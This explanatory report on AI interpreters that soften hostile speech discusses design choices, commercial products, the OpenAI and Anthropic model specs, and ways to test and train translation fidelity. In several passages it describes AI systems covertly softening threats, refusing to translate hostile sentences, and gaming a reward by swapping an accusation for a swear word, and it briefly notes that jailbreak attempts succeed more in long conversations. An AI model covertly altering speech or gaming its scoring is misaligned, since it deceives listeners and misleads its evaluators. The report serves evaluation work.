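Consent from both parties is better than consent from one, but it may not be freely given. A driver who wants to go home will probably agree to anything proposed through an officer's camera. The request for consent also has to pass through the interpreter, and the Kansas search showed how a clumsy translation can undermine consent. Developers can avoid this by having human translators prepare the notice in each language beforehand. Even then, the two parties can't consent on behalf of a judge who later relies on the transcript, so the device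 should keep the original words.

### Five ways to design an interpreter

The table shows how five designs would handle the elder's "You are a liar and the son of a liar." The times are again based on 150 words a minute.

| Design | What happens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful by default | The leader hears "You're a liar, and your father was a liar too." | None |
| Confirm first | The elder hears "Shall I translate that exactly, or do you want to rephrase it?" | About 5 seconds, plus his answer |
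| Neutral with a label | The leader hears "You haven't been honest with us. Interpreter's note: the original was harsher and also insulted your father." | About 3 seconds |
| Original on request | The leader hears the labeled version and can ask for the full rendering. | About 3 seconds, plus 4 if he asks |
| Separate mediator | The leader hears the full rendering, and a mediator then speaks in its own name. | Possibly minutes |

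Rendering everything in full is the fastest design and applies the same rule to both sides. Leaving out a softening feature isn't enough to achieve this, because a model may soften without being asked, and more in one language than in another. Full rendering also lets people misuse the interpreter. A man who wants to frighten a benefits clerk can have it repeat his slurs clearly, as often as he likes. The office can respond as it would to abuse in its own language, by warning him and then ending the conversation.

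Asking the elder to confirm a phrase respects his right to choose his words, but the leader has to wait while the elder and the device talk in a language the leader doesn't know. The device should at least tell the leader that it is checking a phrase. Confirming may also be unfair to one side. Suppose the device mistakes 5% of one side's harmless remarks for severe insults and 15% of the other's, perhaps because it handles one dialect poorly. Over 40 harmless turns each, it interrupts the first side twice and the second six times, which makes the second side look bad-tempered.

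The question also puts pressure on the speaker, so its wording matters. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar case from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under the spec, a model may help a user reflect before sending an angry email he might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. By that standard, an interpreter may ask the elder whether he means the insult, but may not soften it just because he will probably be sorry.

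If the elder answers "Exactly as I said it", his outburst has become a deliberate insult, and the leader may deserve to know that. This design is a bad fit for threats, because the listener may be in danger while the device waits for an answer. It also hardly works in simultaneous interpreting, where the speaker doesn't stop.

A label works only if it is accurate. "The original was harsher" could refer to anything from "liar" to an obscenity, and a leader told only that the elder insulted his father may imagine something worse than what the elder said. A beep over a swear word is the crudest label of this kind. Whoever controls the system could also make an opponent look abusive by labeling only that opponent's remarks. A device should speak its labels in a different voice, or the listener may think the speaker said them.

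Giving the original on request corrects a poor label. The leader needs a full translation, because he couldn't use a recording in the elder's language on the spot, although a bilingual person could check it later. He may also not want to ask for an insult to be repeated in front of his men. A screen would let him read it privately, but this favors people who can read and have time to. Stored recordings are also risky, because one side might leak them or use them in court.

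A mediator can do openly what a softening interpreter does secretly, such as propose a pause or find wording both men can accept. AUSIT lets its interpreters take on another role only if all parties agree on where interpreting stops. With AI, separate systems for interpreting and mediating would be safer than one that does both, because the elder's private concessions to a combined system might influence how it renders his public words. Mediation is the slowest design, and whoever pays for the mediator may influence what it proposes.

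In most quarrels, a sensible default would be to translate everything in full but let each listener choose neutral versions of insults, labeled as such, with the full wording available on request. The interpreter should still translate threats, demands and deadlines in full.

### Software that calms angry callers

Companies already sell software that softens hostility between people who share a language, and its makers have had to decide whom to tell about the softening.

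The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank developed a system that makes angry callers sound calmer to call-center staff. SoftBank (2024) described it as a research project called "Emotion Canceling." SoftBank (2026) announced its commercial launch as SoftVoice on February 2, 2026, ahead of a Japanese rule, due that October, requiring companies to protect staff from abusive customers. The software changes features of the caller's voice, such as pitch and intensity, but not the words. In the development version, operators could choose the voice they heard, according to *SoftBank AI will soften complaining customers’ voices for BPOs*.

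In SoftBank's tests, an index of perceived anger fell by more than 30%, with no measurable loss of call quality or increase in the time operators spent on calls. The tests don't show whether operators finished work less stressed or whether callers got their problems solved.

SoftBank also says that the speech keeps its meaning, which can't always be true. "Wonderful service you have here" is a complaint when said with a sneer, but a gentle voice would turn it into a compliment. The developers knew that sarcasm was part of the problem, because the earlier version learned from sarcastic speech, among other kinds of expression.

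SoftVoice can also play automated warnings, in three stages, to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. But SoftBank's announcement doesn't mention telling callers that the software changes their voices. A company that uses SoftVoice without telling callers is softening covertly, even if its operators have agreed to it. The harm is usually small, because the operator still gets every word. But a caller who shouts because he thinks nobody is taking him seriously may get a relaxed answer and shout louder. The company could make the softening open by mentioning it in the recorded greeting.

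### Co-parenting apps

Separated parents often have to write to each other about their children, and some can't do it without fighting. Two apps soften their messages, one at the sender's end and the other at the recipient's.

OurFamilyWizard's *Tonemeter & Writing Assistant* describes two tools for a parent writing a message, one that flags language that could raise tension and another that suggests a calmer version. The sender can ignore the suggestions, and the other parent sees neither the flags nor the first draft, according to OurFamilyWizard's help pages. The recipient may not know that software helped with the wording, but the sender has approved it. This confirm-first design is closer to a person editing their own message than to an interpreter changing it.

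According to an OurFamilyWizard press release, the tool helped 2,500 parents rewrite more than 10,000 messages in a six-month trial, or about four each, and 90% of users called the suggestions helpful. The 90% figure doesn't measure whether the parents argued less.

The BestInterest app neutralizes hostile messages before its user reads them, and the other parent doesn't have to use the app or agree to it. Kids First Co-Parenting, a podcast that interviewed the app's founder, Sol Kennedy, describes it as turning inflammatory language into clear requests and combining a flood of messages into one daily notification. Emergency messages still arrive immediately. The app keeps the originals, and users can export them unaltered, with timestamps, for a judge.

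A BestInterest user has agreed to the softening and can look up what the other parent wrote, as in the original-on-request design. The other parent may not know about the softening, so it can still be covert. The main danger is threats. If a filter reduces "Have them home by six or you'll regret it" to a request to have the children home by six, the threat stays hidden until someone opens the original. The user's safety then depends on whether the app treats the message as an emergency. The published claims about BestInterest come from its app-store listing and the podcast, so they describe what it is supposed to do but are not evidence that it reduces conflict.

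BestInterest advertises that it works with OurFamilyWizard, so software can soften the same message twice. A father might accept a calmer draft in one app, and the mother might then read an even calmer version in the other. She can recover the message he sent, but not his original draft.

### When one side pays for the interpreter

A landlord who pays for an AI interpreter may expect it to follow his instructions, and one built into a body camera belongs to the police. AUSIT expects its interpreters to stay impartial whoever hires them, and to disclose conflicts of interest, including those that affect their employers. Diplomats don't rely on impartiality alone, because each side normally brings its own interpreter, who can also catch the other interpreter's mistakes.

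Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy for ending the war in Ukraine, broke with that practice. He went without his own interpreter in three high-level meetings and relied on the Kremlin's when he met Vladimir Putin, according to the American Translators Association's *Trump Envoy Relied on Kremlin Interpreter in Meetings with Putin* (2025). The Kremlin's interpreters may have rendered every word faithfully, but Witkoff doesn't speak Russian and had no interpreter of his own to check their work, notice if a threat was softened, or note down the Russian wording.

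A driver who depends on an officer's body camera is in a similar position, except that Witkoff could have brought someone.

A fair way to divide control is to let each person give instructions only about his own words and what he hears. An officer could then have the camera phrase his order more politely, but not soften the driver's protest for the record. If the police department wants to remove swearing from everything the camera says, it should tell drivers as well as officers. If the driver has a translation app on his phone, the officer should let him use it, since a second system might reveal an error in the first, particularly if it runs on a different model.

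### What OpenAI's rules cover

AI interpreters have no professional code of their own. The closest thing is the rules that AI companies publish for their models.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content that a user supplies. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this rule and its exception, sexual content involving minors. Translation is a kind of transformation, and a report on TechYes uses a sentence about drugs as an example of what a model should be able to translate. A model that follows the rule should therefore translate an insult that it would never write on its own. But the rule doesn't require the model to keep the insult at full strength, so the model can soften it and still comply.

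OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version organizes the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the overall approach similar, so the permission to translate offensive text probably remains.

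Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, honesty and care, apply to softening. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, so a model that softens a remark and presents the result as a plain translation does not meet that standard. Care includes following relevant professional norms. For an interpreter, those could be AUSIT's ban on softening or the looser British code, and the two would produce different translations of "son of a liar."

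Faithfulness to human intent raises the question of whose intent counts. Under the Model Spec, developers direct an application and users direct the model's work within it, but two people in a quarrel want opposite things from one interpreter. The spec's new section on memory and context could make this worse, since Mowshowitz reports that models should use what they know about a user, silently where possible, without overriding the details of a request. If a model remembers that an officer likes courteous language and applies this preference to a driver's words, it covertly softens them without anyone having asked.

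Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now depend more on users' preferences. Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so buyers of an AI interpreter still have to test it.

### What Anthropic's rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. (Goffman uses "principal" in a different sense.) The document specifically says that when Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party is not. Claude should still be honest and considerate toward the other party, as in a negotiation, but should not represent that party's interests.

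This makes Claude more like a delegation's own interpreter than a court interpreter, who owes both sides the same service. At a traffic stop, the police department and the officer would be the principals. If the driver asked the camera to translate his words exactly, the request alone would not oblige Claude to do so, though its duty to be honest with him might.

It is unclear how far that duty extends to renderings. Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should avoid even white lies and basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. It describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Covertly softening a threat is plainly deception by this definition, but open softening is not. The constitution also lists unnecessary disclaimers and giving a user a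 watered-down version of a task without explanation as faults.

But Askell and Carlsmith apply the honesty rules only to Claude's own sincere assertions. When Claude translates "You are a liar", the accusation is the elder's. One can reply that with every translation the interpreter also implicitly asserts "This is what he said", and that covert softening makes this assertion false. The reply is convincing, but the section on honesty doesn't mention translation, so Anthropic hasn't clearly adopted it.

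Instructions about tone leave another gap. Anthropic generally lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, restrict what it does if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. One of Anthropic's examples is a request not to curse, which Claude can follow even from an ordinary user. This is harmless when Claude is speaking for itself, but in an interpreting app it could lead Claude to clean up one person's words before the other hears them. Operators may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, but only the general rule against deception protects a driver who is not a user.

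## Testing and training AI interpreters to keep the force of what is said

To find out how much its translating body cameras will soften what a driver says, a police department needs someone to test the system with hostile speech and compare the force of the original with that of the translation. It can't learn this from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules or from a demonstration that uses only friendly speech.

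### Graded insults and threats

The test sentences should vary in hostility but not in content. Otherwise, a system that is simply bad at translating talk about wells could look like one that softens insults. For the dispute at the well, one series might run:

| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Could your men please leave the well by Friday?" |
| 2 | "Your men have to leave the well by Friday." |
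| 3 | "Get your men off the well by Friday." |
| 4 | "Get your damn men off the well by Friday." |
| 5 | "Get those filthy dogs you call men off the well by Friday." |

Every sentence contains the same demand and deadline, so an evaluator can check separately whether the interpreter kept them. The separation is imperfect because step 5 also includes a claim about the men.

Threats need their own series, since a threat can be serious without being rude. "We might take them off", "We'll take them off" and "By God, we'll take them off" have the same actor and act, and differ only in how committed the speaker is.

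Native speakers of each language should write their own series. If the evaluators wrote everything in English and translated it, any softening in their translations would become part of the test. Evaluators should test both directions, because a system that softens Spanish into English but not English into Spanish makes the driver sound calmer than he is while conveying the officer's words at full force.

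Bilingual raters then score every original and every rendering from 0 to 10 for how hostile it would sound to a native listener. No rater should score both versions of the same sentence, because the first score tends to influence the second. Mixing the renderings with sentences written by native speakers keeps raters from guessing which are renderings. Raters also score neutral sentences in both languages, so the evaluator can check whether they use the scale differently in each. If polite requests average 2 in one language and 1 in the other, the evaluator can subtract those averages before comparing scores.

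### Signed error

The basic measurement is the difference between the two scores:

signed error = rendering's score − original's score

The signed error is the rendering's score minus the original's, so it is negative when the interpreter softens a remark and positive when it sharpens one. If the elder's insult scores 8 and its rendering scores 5, the signed error is −3.

The average over a whole test can hide serious errors. In this example with invented numbers, the test has 40 sentences at each of three levels:

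| Severity | Original | Rendering | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Severe | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The overall average is 0, so a company could truthfully advertise that its system neither softens nor sharpens on average. Yet a slightly annoyed man comes across as rude, and a furious one as only somewhat angrier than that. The system has shrunk the 6-point gap between them to 2. GPT-4's translations of Wikipedia editors' messages showed a similar pull toward the middle.

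Errors can also cancel within a severity level. If the system makes half of the moderate sentences 1 point too harsh and the other half 1 point too mild, the average error is 0. The evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the errors, ignoring direction. If every mild sentence is off by 2 points, every moderate one by 1 and every severe one by 2, that figure is (2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.7 points.

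Sorting sentences by the raters' own scores creates a false impression of softening. Raters are inconsistent, so the sentences they score highest include some they happened to overrate. If a sentence belongs at 7 but the raters give it an 8, a faithful rendering will probably score about 7, which looks like softening by 1 point. Sorting by the step the writers intended, or by scores from a separate group of raters, avoids this problem.

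Forty sentences per level are enough to detect large errors but not small ones. If the signed errors typically vary by 1.5 points around their average, the margin of error is about 2 × 1.5 ÷ √40, or plus or minus half a point. The test would clearly detect a 2-point softening, but a 0.3-point difference between two products could easily be due to chance.

Human interpreters should render the same sentences for comparison. The interpreters in the European Parliament weakened or removed nearly three in four insults, so a device could do better than people and still leave listeners badly informed.

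### Refusals and disclaimers

A refusal has no hostility score, so the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose system A renders all 100 severe insults but makes them 1 point too mild on average, while system B refuses 30 and renders the other 70 at the right strength. If the evaluator leaves out refusals, B looks perfect, though its listeners never hear 30 of the insults. If each refusal counts as a hostility score of 0 and the refused insults average 8, B's average signed error is 0.3 × (−8) = −2.4. B then looks much worse than A, but this method counts a refusal, which the listener can notice, as if it were covert softening.

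Evaluators should report refusals separately for each severity level, beside the signed error for the sentences the system did translate. Refusals tend to cluster among the most hostile sentences, as they did when Chen and Chen had Llama-3.1-8B polish messages. A bilingual person should read the suspected refusals, because software that looks for English phrases misses refusals in other languages.

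Tests should also measure the effect of disclaimers separately. Raters can score the rendering once without the disclaimer and once with it, to show whether the disclaimer changes how hostile the remark seems.

The evaluator should run each sentence through the system several times, since refusals are partly random. They should also test with the settings that the police or the court will use, including the system prompt, which can change how often a model refuses.

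### Existing ways to score lost force

Professional evaluators often mark each error in a translation and label its type. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, found that MQM, a widely used set of labels, was too coarse. Their annotators marked 6,113 errors that six language models made when translating television dialogue between English and Arabic dialects. Under MQM, 60% of the errors fell into one category, "mistranslation".

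Their replacement, LQM, sorts errors by the level of language at which they occur. One of its categories, speech acts, covers translations that fail to convey the force of the original, as when a polite request becomes a command. The annotators put 104 errors, or 1.7%, in this category. Another 31 were errors of register.

Those low numbers are weak evidence about quarrels, because nobody chose the sentences for their hostility. The category also doesn't record whether a translation became milder or harsher, though an evaluator could easily add that label. Some errors that would weaken a threat fall under other categories. One model translated the Arabic for "by God", which the speaker had used for emphasis, as "God willing". Magdy and colleagues class this as a mistake with a discourse marker, a word that organizes talk. The same mistake would turn "By God, we'll take them off" into "God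 willing, we'll take them off."

LQM gives a minor error a weight of 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 25:

score = 100 × (1 − total weight ÷ number of words), with a minimum of 0

Suppose a 32-word rendering of the elder's speech has one error, a weakened threat. Under LQM, it scores 97 if the annotator calls the error minor, 84 if major and 22 if critical. When two people annotated the same translations, their agreement on severity was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone who uses LQM for hostile speech should set a rule in advance, for instance that a lost threat is always critical.

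In *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers instead rated whole translations, scoring 416 English translations from Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam on a scale of 1 to 5. A 5 means the translation fully keeps the speaker's intention, including tone and cultural nuance. A 3 means it keeps the core intention but loses the nuance, and a 1 means it is misleading. Raters were told not to reward fluent sentences that missed the point, and not to deduct much for bad grammar.

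One Punjabi speaker warned a listener not to take Surinder's advice, because Surinder was a complete fool. The model Sarvam-105B translated this as "He made a fool of himself by not listening to Surinder's advice," which moves the insult from Surinder to someone who ignored him. The human rater gave the translation 1 out of 5. COMET, an automatic program that compares a translation with a human one, gave it 0.76 on a scale where 1 is best. COMET's scores mostly agreed with the raters', with a correlation of 0.86, so its average would not reveal a mistake like this.

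VakyArth also shows why a test needs to include insults that contain no rude words. In one Punjabi item, somebody arrives late and an aunt says, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models that Singh and colleagues tested took this for a sincere welcome. The item tested understanding, but a model that makes the same mistake while interpreting may well choose a warm tone in the other language.

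The five-point scale doesn't show the direction of an error, so a rendering that is too polite and one that is too harsh can both get a 3. The raters also had the original in front of them, and with only one rater per language, nobody could check whether another speaker would have agreed. The scale would work best alongside signed error, because the scale catches an insult rendered with the wrong target, which a hostility score can miss.

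### Scores depend on the guidelines

A system can also lose points for being faithful. *When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) examines four collections of social media posts with human translations used to score machine translation. In all four, the translators were supposed to replace a swear word with an equivalent one. Three also keep capital letters and drawn-out words used for emphasis, but the fourth, RoCS-MT, corrects them. A furious "NOPE" becomes an ordinary "nope" in RoCS-MT's reference translation, so a system that keeps the capitals no longer matches it.

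The researchers gave language models each collection's guidelines and compared their COMET scores, here out of 100. On a collection of football tweets, the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 83.2 without guidelines to 85.6 with the matching ones. On RoCS-MT, its score fell from 76.4 to 74.5 when it followed the guidelines of PFSMB, the collection that keeps the most informal features. Human judges also compared translations of 50 PFSMB posts. They preferred those made with the matching guidelines in 38% of cases and those made without guidelines in 12%, and had no preference in the rest.

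A version of COMET that works without a human translation tended to give higher scores to standard, tidy language. A company that uses it to choose between models could pick the one that cleans up angry speech the most.

Before testing an interpreter, an evaluator should choose a rule, such as AUSIT's Int4, and give it to the system, the raters and anyone who writes reference translations. Otherwise the test partly measures whether they all happened to follow the same rule.

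Instructions to keep offensive language can have side effects. All four sets of guidelines told the models to preserve profanity. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 3% of the posts without guidelines, but up to 8% with them. Gemma sometimes added swear words that weren't in the original. Nishimwe and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but a test of an instruction against softening must also check whether the model makes the language harsher.

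### Why toxicity classifiers can't replace the raters

Bilingual raters are expensive, so developers may want a toxicity classifier to score the originals and renderings instead. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language. Alastruey and colleagues built OmniTOX, the classifier behind Meta's latest measurements of added toxicity, to cover 1,600 languages, and tested it in 30. It scored a toxic sentence higher than a harmless one 97% of the time in the best of these languages and 66% of the time in the worst. Guessing would achieve 50%. In a language where the classifier does as poorly as it did in the worst, many signed errors would come from the classifier rather than the interpreter.

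OmniTOX also learned from yes-or-no labels, which don't distinguish a rude remark from a vile one. About 40% of its training examples were in English or Spanish, so it may miss what speakers of other languages find offensive.

Dialects and mixed languages also make hostility harder to detect. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) report in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that detectors work less well when people switch languages mid-sentence or write one language in another's script. Lists of offensive words miss altered spellings and insults that use none of the listed words. Ge and colleagues, who translated Singlish insults, warn that hostility that depends on context is hard to detect and may disappear in translation.

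Translating everything into English and using an English classifier doesn't solve the problem. Dan and colleagues point out that the translation can introduce or hide toxicity. Auditing an interpreter this way would also be circular, because it would use one machine translation to check another.

A classifier is still useful for finding suspicious cases. If it scores an original far higher than its rendering, a bilingual reviewer can check the pair. The evaluator should also send reviewers a random sample of the pairs the classifier passes, to estimate how much it misses.

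### Long meetings

In a real quarrel, an insult can depend on something said much earlier. "Just like your father" contains no hostile word, but it is a serious insult if the elder called the leader's father a liar an hour earlier. A system that translates each sentence separately has no access to the earlier remark. VakyArth contains only single remarks and short passages, so it can't show how a system handles such references.

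A long meeting also gives a system more chances to fail. Suppose it loses the force of one hostile remark in 100, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once in a meeting with 100 hostile remarks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A system that is right 99% of the time would therefore misinform someone in most such meetings.

A model's behavior may also change as a conversation gets longer. Dan and colleagues describe research in which automatically generated attempts to make models produce harmful content succeeded more often in longer conversations, and in which tests with single English messages greatly underestimated the risk. That research didn't concern translation, but it is a reason not to assume that an interpreter will behave the same way in its third hour as in its first minute.

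An evaluator can test this by putting the same insult near the beginning, middle and end of a scripted meeting and comparing the signed errors. Some scripts should be friendly until the insult, in case a long run of courteous turns makes the model more courteous. In others, each side's reply should depend on the previous rendering, to show whether a softened threat causes a misunderstanding like the one the elder and the leader had.

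### Anger in the voice

Written tests miss the hostility in a speaker's voice. Testers can measure it by having actors say the same words calmly and angrily, then asking listeners to score separately how hostile the original recording and the synthetic voice sound.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a test of speech-to-speech translation between Chinese and English with 32.6 hours of clips from sources such as television drama, news and interviews. The researchers scored six systems from 1 to 5 on how well each kept the speaker's emotion, including its type, its intensity and the speaker's attitude.

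| Type of system | Emotion score | Best word accuracy, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Through text, then a synthetic voice | 1.67 to 1.73 | 41.6 |
| End-to-end | 3.10 to 3.82 | 30.8 |

Word accuracy here means the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The systems that translated through text scored higher on word accuracy but lost most of the emotion. They also imitated the speaker's voice, which could mislead a listener more than an obviously artificial voice would, because the leader would hear what sounded like the elder himself speaking calmly.

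The researchers also had the text-based systems describe the emotion and style in words and pass this description to the voice program. Doing so changed the emotion scores by at most 0.02 points, so a developer can't assume that adding "say this angrily" will restore the anger.

The pattern reversed for laughter, crying and audible breaths. The text-based systems marked these sounds in the transcript and scored between 2.05 and 2.31 for keeping them, while no end-to-end system scored above 1.58. All of these scores are low. Losing these sounds matters between opponents because a contemptuous laugh can turn "You're very brave" into an insult.

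STEB measures how closely the two recordings match, not the direction of any difference. A low score could mean that the interpreter made an angry speaker sound calm or a calm one sound angry. Cheng and colleagues also don't report anger separately. Their clips last 3 to 30 seconds, so the test has the same problem with long meetings as VakyArth.

Most of the scores came from an AI judge. One model described how each recording sounded, another summarized the description, and the judge compared the summaries. For emotion, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.52, close to the 0.58 between one person and another. A model that listened to both recordings directly reached only 0.04. This check covered 160 pairs of recordings, and the researchers kept only those on which people agreed reasonably well. It still suggests that evaluators should compare any AI judge with human listeners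 before trusting it.

Two other projects try to improve the systems. *StressTransfer* (2025) introduces a model that translates speech and marks which words to stress, so that the synthetic voice can reproduce the speaker's emphasis. In its own tests, the method preserved emphasis better than earlier systems. Stress matters for threats because stressing "we" in "We will take them off" emphasizes who will act, while stressing "will" insists that it will happen. *MoVE* (2026) adapts an existing audio language model to carry laughter and crying into the translation. It reports that few existing recordings are suitable for this training. Recordings of insults spoken with equal anger in two languages are presumably even rarer.

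### Removing added toxicity

Developers have tested ways to stop translation systems from adding offensive words. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2024) describes MinTox, a method developed at Meta that works without retraining the model. MinTox checks each translation against a list of offensive words and, if it finds one, checks the original in the same way. If the original has none, MinTox translates the sentence again and blocks the model from using the offensive words it found. When "I'm a stocky girl" became "I'm a stupid girl" in Spanish, the second attempt used the correct word, "robusta".

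MinTox removed 25% to 95% of the added toxicity, depending on the languages and the task. It worked much better for written translations than spoken ones, partly because it controls only the text, not the later steps that produce the voice.

If the original contains an offensive word, MinTox leaves the translation alone. Costa-jussà and colleagues designed it this way because a translation should be faithful even to toxic speech. But MinTox never checks whether the translation of an offensive original has lost the offensive language.

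MinTox can even soften a correct translation. Suppose a driver uses a dialect insult that isn't on the list for his language, and the system correctly translates it with an English swear word that is on the English list. MinTox would classify the original as harmless and translate it again without the swear word. Gaps in the list for one language would therefore soften the speech of its speakers.

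García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-Jussà (2024), in *ReSeTOX*, tested another method. When a toxicity detector reacts to a partly finished translation, ReSeTOX slightly changes the model's internal calculations and chooses the next word again. It looks for the change that minimizes

α × toxicity + (1 − α) × departure from the model's original choice

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. A higher α removes more offensive words but allows the translation to change more. Across 164 languages, the method reduced added toxicity by 57%.

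The second part of the formula compares the new word probabilities with the model's old ones, not with the speaker's words, so it can't measure whether the translation keeps their meaning. In one example, the model had translated "dreadlocked grandfathers" into Spanish as grandfathers with "tits". ReSeTOX changed this to "daring" grandfathers, which is inoffensive but still wrong.

ReSeTOX is also riskier than MinTox for an interpreter because, according to Costa-jussà and colleagues, it acts on any toxicity in the output, whether or not the speaker put it there. If the elder swore at the leader, ReSeTOX would try to remove the swearing.

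García Gilabert and colleagues call both deleted and added toxicity significant mistakes, and Alastruey and colleagues call both critical. Both teams concentrate on added toxicity because users find it worse. But for the leader at the well, a deleted insult may be more dangerous than an added one.

MinTox can forbid an offensive word without knowing the right one. Running it in reverse, by forbidding mild words, wouldn't be enough to restore lost insults, because a system that can't say "dishonest" still has to choose between "liar" and something worse. A more promising approach, still only a proposal, is to generate several renderings and choose the one whose force is closest to the original's. This would require a reliable way to score force in both languages.

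### Training examples that keep the force

Another tested method changes the training data. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe earlier work at Meta in which researchers reduced added toxicity by removing sentence pairs if only one side contained toxic language. The filter should also remove pairs in which a human translator softened an insult, leaving the model fewer examples of softening. But the published evaluations measured only added toxicity, so this second benefit is untested. Using the filter also requires detecting toxicity in both languages and retraining the whole system.

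*Translate, then Detect* showed that extra training on translation reduces refusals. Giving GPT-4 examples that were similar in politeness and written by native writers helped it keep the tone. Instructions to preserve tone help some models but not others. None of these experiments trained a model specifically to translate insults and threats without softening them.

A developer who wanted to train an AI interpreter to keep the force of hostile speech would need new examples. Dan and colleagues list several collections, including one in nine languages, that pair each toxic sentence with a neutral version of the same content. Researchers built them to teach models to remove hostility, but a developer could have skilled translators translate both versions faithfully. A model trained on these translations could learn to preserve the difference between hostile and neutral sentences.

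The translators would need clear instructions and more tolerance for ugly language than the volunteers in the Singlish study had. Test sentences must stay out of the training data, or the model could score well just by memorizing them.

### Rewarding accuracy in both directions

Preference training could also favor fidelity if the people who compare renderings have the right instructions. The raters would have to be bilingual and, unlike the readers of the Japanese emails, see the original. Someone who sees only the two renderings will tend to choose the more pleasant one.

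Raters should be instructed to prefer the rendering whose force is closer to the original's, and to count one that is too mild as just as bad as one that is too harsh. Some comparisons should pair a smooth but softened sentence with a clumsier one that keeps the insult, because raters are most likely to choose wrongly out of habit in these cases. The choices also have to include forceful renderings, since training can't reward renderings that aren't among the choices.

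Developers could build the same principle into a reward. The following formula is an illustration and doesn't come from a published system:

reward = accuracy − k × |signed error|

Accuracy is a score from 0 to 10 for keeping the content, and k sets how much force matters. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts. Suppose k is 2 and an insult has a hostility of 6:

| Rendering | Accuracy | Hostility | Reward | Reward if only sharpening counts |
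|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened | 9 | 3 | 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 | 9 |
| Faithful but slightly clumsy | 8 | 6 | 8 − 2 × 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Sharpened | 9 | 9 | 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 | 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 |

When the penalty treats softening and sharpening equally, the faithful rendering gets the highest reward. If the developer penalizes only sharpening, as someone concerned only with added toxicity would, the softened rendering gets the highest reward and the model learns to soften.

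A developer might compromise by penalizing sharpening three times as heavily as softening, since a false threat can start a fight. But this would teach the model to soften whenever it is unsure. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to an unfamiliar insult having a strength of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Its best choice is a rendering at 5 if both errors are penalized equally, but at 4 if sharpening is penalized three times as heavily. The bias would be greatest for the languages and dialects in which the model is least proficient.

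A model can also learn to score well without being faithful, for example by replacing an accusation with a swear word, which keeps the measured hostility the same. The accuracy score therefore has to cover who insulted whom and, for threats, the condition, the deadline and the commitment. If a classifier supplies the hostility scores, the model also learns the classifier's mistakes, so developers should use this reward only in languages where bilingual people have confirmed the classifier's scores.

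### Separating moderation from rendering

A company may have good reasons to shield people from abuse, such as a clerk's request not to hear slurs. But if it trained the interpreting model to leave slurs out, nobody could tell a deliberate omission from an error, and the model would also omit them for every other user.

A safer design, also still a proposal, would have the interpreting model produce the full rendering and a separate program pass it on or alter it, according to settings the users know about. For the clerk, the program could replace slurs with labeled neutral versions.

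The separate program needs both the original and the translation, so that it can recognize an insult that was in the original and request a new translation if the insult was added, as MinTox does.

The extra step in this arrangement takes time, which is scarce in simultaneous interpreting, and the company has to hold, at least briefly, material it would rather not show. The arrangement also works only if the interpreting model doesn't soften the words itself. An evaluator can check this by running the graded test on the interpreting model alone and then on the complete device. Softening that appears only in the second test comes from the filter or the synthetic voice, and the company can correct it without retraining the interpreting model.
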